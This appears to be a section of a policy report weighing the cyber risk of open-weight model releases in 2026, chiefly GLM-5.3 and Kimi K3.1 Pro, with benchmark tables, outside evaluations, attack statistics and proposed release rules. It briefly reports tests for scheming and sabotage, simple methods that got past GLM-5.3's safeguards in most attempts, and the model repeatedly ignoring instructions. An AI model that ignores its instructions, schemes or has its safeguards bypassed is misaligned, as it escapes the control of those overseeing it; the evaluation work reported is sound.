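- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

Finally, the company retrained the models to find their worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

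This is a *de minimis* claim against the best-open-model baseline, but the company called such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. These questions are worth asking even about a model with ordinary test scores, because a model that is easier to use can lead to more attempts at misuse.

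Thinking Machines Lab also wants developers to consider whether the world is ready for a model. It proposes to widen access in stages, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer might first offer monitored access, then let customers retrain a hosted copy, and publish the weights once defences had improved. The company acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that each widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

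Comparison with other open models is a better way to judge the risk of hacking than the risk of harmful advice to vulnerable users, because a similar chatbot elsewhere does not offset the harm from that advice. Handshake AI's tests are therefore most useful for measuring Inkling's total risk.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it considered too good at hacking to publish immediately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds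 before.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, collects Z.ai's own scores, which show how much the model had improved on GLM-5.2, released in June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
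| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (tasks on a command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

The largest gains were in exploiting flaws, which is closer to an actual attack than finding them. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the best American models that Z.ai compared it with on CyberGym, but was well behind on ExploitBench. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a score of 78.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

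Z.ai wrote that these abilities emerged faster than it expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise, so only the size of the improvement can have surprised Z.ai.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to train gpt-oss for hacking and barely raised its scores. A similar study of GLM-5.2 in June might also have found little, but two months later Z.ai had more than doubled the exploitation score from the same base model. A developer that tests for the most dangerous version others could make therefore has to guess how well they can train it.

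Publishing GLM-5.3 added to the danger because it gave the model's abilities to people who couldn't have built it themselves. From June, anyone with GLM-5.2 could in principle have trained it into something like GLM-5.3, but few groups have Z.ai's staff, data and computers.

The benefit of the two-week delay is unclear. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only a copy that Z.ai hosts. The training to reject malicious tasks comes with the weights, but users can train it away. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge the effect of the delay. Partners may have fixed some flaws, but two weeks is a short time for the rest of the world to install the fixes.

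Z.ai's behaviour fits the tolerable category for those two weeks, when it restricted access and tried to reduce the risk, much as its later framework with Concordia AI recommends. It then treated the remaining risk as acceptable by publishing the weights on 28 August. It released comparisons with closed models and with its own previous model, and the comparison with its previous model is evidence that the marginal risk was large.

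### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Several outside groups tested GLM-5.3 after its release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) had found that model potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

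Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to trusted defenders, because it could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

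Fasano and colleagues also used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people distrust open ones, but the exploit test matters more here than the safeguard test, because even strong safeguards would have protected mainly the hosted version.

Japan's AI Safety Institute made the most useful comparison for marginal risk. On 30 October, it found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The finding agrees with Z.ai's own figures and makes it hard to call the increase over earlier open models trivial.

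The security research firm Irregular ran longer tests. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, a danger that doesn't depend on whether attackers already have a similar model.

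Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to find a weakness in the Firefox browser and build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. The attack worked on real software, although a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts open models slightly further behind overall than AISI's July estimate of four to seven months.

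These results make it fairly clear that GLM-5.3 could do much more than earlier open models, and that it was nearly as capable as a model Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier. None of the tests measured how many more attacks would succeed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to make its model worse at hacking before publishing it. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%.

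The fall from 90.5% to 81% measures the effect of the filtering. It isn't a marginal risk, because Moonshot never published the unfiltered model, so no attacker had it. The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor. Without the filtering it would have gained 57.5, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the increase.

The filtering may have done so little because hacking depends heavily on general skill with computers. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed hacking challenges mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. Training a model to overcome these weaknesses for ordinary programming also makes it better at hacking. Filtering is not always effective in biology either. OpenAI roughly halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as one trained without the cut.

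The score of 81% also describes the model before anyone retrains it on hacking material.

Moonshot's approach resembles the British duty to keep reducing tolerable risks. By that standard, a developer has to show why it stopped reducing risk where it did. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model overall in early December, even after the filtering, so Moonshot might have been able to remove more.

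How much risk the release added depends on how Kimi compares with GLM-5.3, which had been public for more than two months. If the two models were equally good at hacking, attackers gained little from Kimi. Comparing Kimi only with Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33%, is not enough, because attackers in November could also use other developers' models.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks increased soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the NCSC found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they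 were not new types of attack, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of those the NCSC had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI. The number of reports can exaggerate the number of separate attacks, because one flaw in a popular product may lead to breaches at many companies.

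Software companies were also disclosing serious flaws at an unusual rate, and people online began to call the month "Black October". This was partly good news, because a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw and wrote a fix. But it also shows attackers where to look on unpatched computers.

These events tested a recent prediction by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models. On 6 October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, he wrote, and after more than a month there was little public evidence of serious harm. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He contrasted this with the views of people who had predicted catastrophe, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an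 actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument but was now nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the coming change in how the industry maintains software, which he described as forced and expensive. He still thought the word suited people who, like him, had already expected a difficult period, but he wished he had defined it. He observed that the chaos had so far mostly affected organisations that run large digital products and had not brought down public infrastructure.

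The lack of a definition for "fine" is a serious weakness, because the prediction could be called correct after almost any outcome short of collapse. A regulator would need to specify in advance what would count as failure, such as a certain number of hospitals losing their systems for a day.

GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April, because defenders had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time, Anthropic's partners used the closed model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September therefore faced better-prepared targets than they would have in the spring. The relatively mild result is partly evidence that delaying a release can work.

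### How much one model can explain

The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having contributed to the rise, since its weights came out on 28 August and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But attackers could also use other open models, stolen or resold accounts, and agent software that kept improving. The weights became available worldwide on the same day, so there is no comparison group of countries without access.

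GLM-5.3 was unusual among open models for its ability to turn flaws into working exploits. If this ability had caused most of the rise, we would expect many attacks through previously unknown flaws, which ordinary security measures often cannot stop. The NCSC instead found that attackers used familiar methods more often. This suggests that they made more attempts, which many cheap models could produce, rather than more difficult ones. Attackers may still have used GLM-5.3 for simple tasks because it was good and had no monitoring.

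The lack of attacks publicly linked to the model, as of early October, is weak evidence in its favour. When someone misuses a hosted model, the developer may have records of the account and the requests. When someone runs downloaded weights, no company has such records, and the victim usually sees only the attack. Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in 100 serious attacks, and investigators could identify the model in one case out of 100. The chance that they would identify it in none of the attacks is:

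*0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%*

An absence of identified cases would then be quite likely even though the model had done considerable harm.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is easier to rule out as a cause of the early part of the rise, because its weights weren't released until November. Its release date also gives a rough estimate of how much sooner attackers got GLM-5.3's abilities than they otherwise would have. If Kimi was about as good at hacking, and Moonshot would have released it on the same day even without GLM-5.3, Z.ai made those abilities available 68 days earlier. Most of the autumn rise happened in those 68 days. If Moonshot released Kimi partly because a similar model was already available, the true gap is longer.

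Tests can show what GLM-5.3 added to the abilities of open models, and the NCSC's report shows that open models as a group helped attackers. But nobody can yet say what share of the damage would have been avoided if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private. A rule that required proof of harm from a single model would almost never block a release, even if open weights together were causing a great deal of harm.

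### What defenders gained

Defenders can use the same abilities to repair software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including operating systems and browsers. Of these, 1,097 were medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues criticize the release but agree that the model can help people secure their systems.

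However, a developer can use its own model to find software flaws without publishing the weights, as both Z.ai and Anthropic did. KIberblick gives the example of an open-source maintainer who would gain from publication because a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own code. A model on his own computer would not have been subject to the company's restrictions. Small projects like his are also less likely than large software companies to be chosen as trusted partners.

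Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated. One successful defence does not protect an organisation that lacks the staff to install it. Defenders also already had a useful open model before August, so the benefit of GLM-5.3, like its risk, is only what it added to GLM-5.2.

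The cost of running the model limits both sides. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and the most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory. A computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely hold a better version. KIberblick argues that an attacker who can afford such hardware could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release lowered the barrier less than the headlines suggested. But a hosted model comes with monitoring and the risk of a ban, which a serious attacker would pay to avoid. Z.ai's licence requires a safety review only from companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, so a smaller host can offer GLM-5.3 without a review.

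On the available evidence, the release probably helped defenders who act quickly and hurt organisations that are slow to install updates. Counting the flaws found and the attacks suffered would not give the net effect, because one unrepaired flaw in a hospital system can matter more than a thousand repaired ones elsewhere.

### Three rules applied to the four releases

The table applies three possible rules to the four models, mainly for hacking and biological misuse. The first bars any model that gives attackers substantial help compared with a world without AI. The second bars any model that adds materially to the best open weights already public. The third caps the total ability of all public weights, for example by forbidding any release that would let people build working exploits more than half as often as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test. If a released model has already broken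 the cap, the third rule allows only models that add nothing material to that one.

The verdicts are judgements based on incomplete evidence. The verdicts on Kimi K3.1 Pro depend on earlier releases, because it would probably have failed both the second and third rules if Moonshot had published first.

| Release | Baseline without AI | Best open model as baseline | Capped total |
|---|---|---|---|
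| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Probably allow: OpenAI judged it below High | Allow, if the regulator accepts a small gain in biology | Allow: it completed no practice-network attack without hints |
| Inkling (July 2026) | Unclear: matching other open models does not answer this question | Allow: its developer found no material addition | Probably allow: its abilities were in line with open models before GLM-5.3 |
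| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Refuse: it can build working exploits without human help | Refuse: it more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation score | Refuse: it built 50 exploits to Mythos Preview's 56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Probably refuse: it scored 81% on a hacking test after filtering | Allow only if GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking | GLM-5.3 had already broken the cap, so allow only if Kimi adds nothing material to it |
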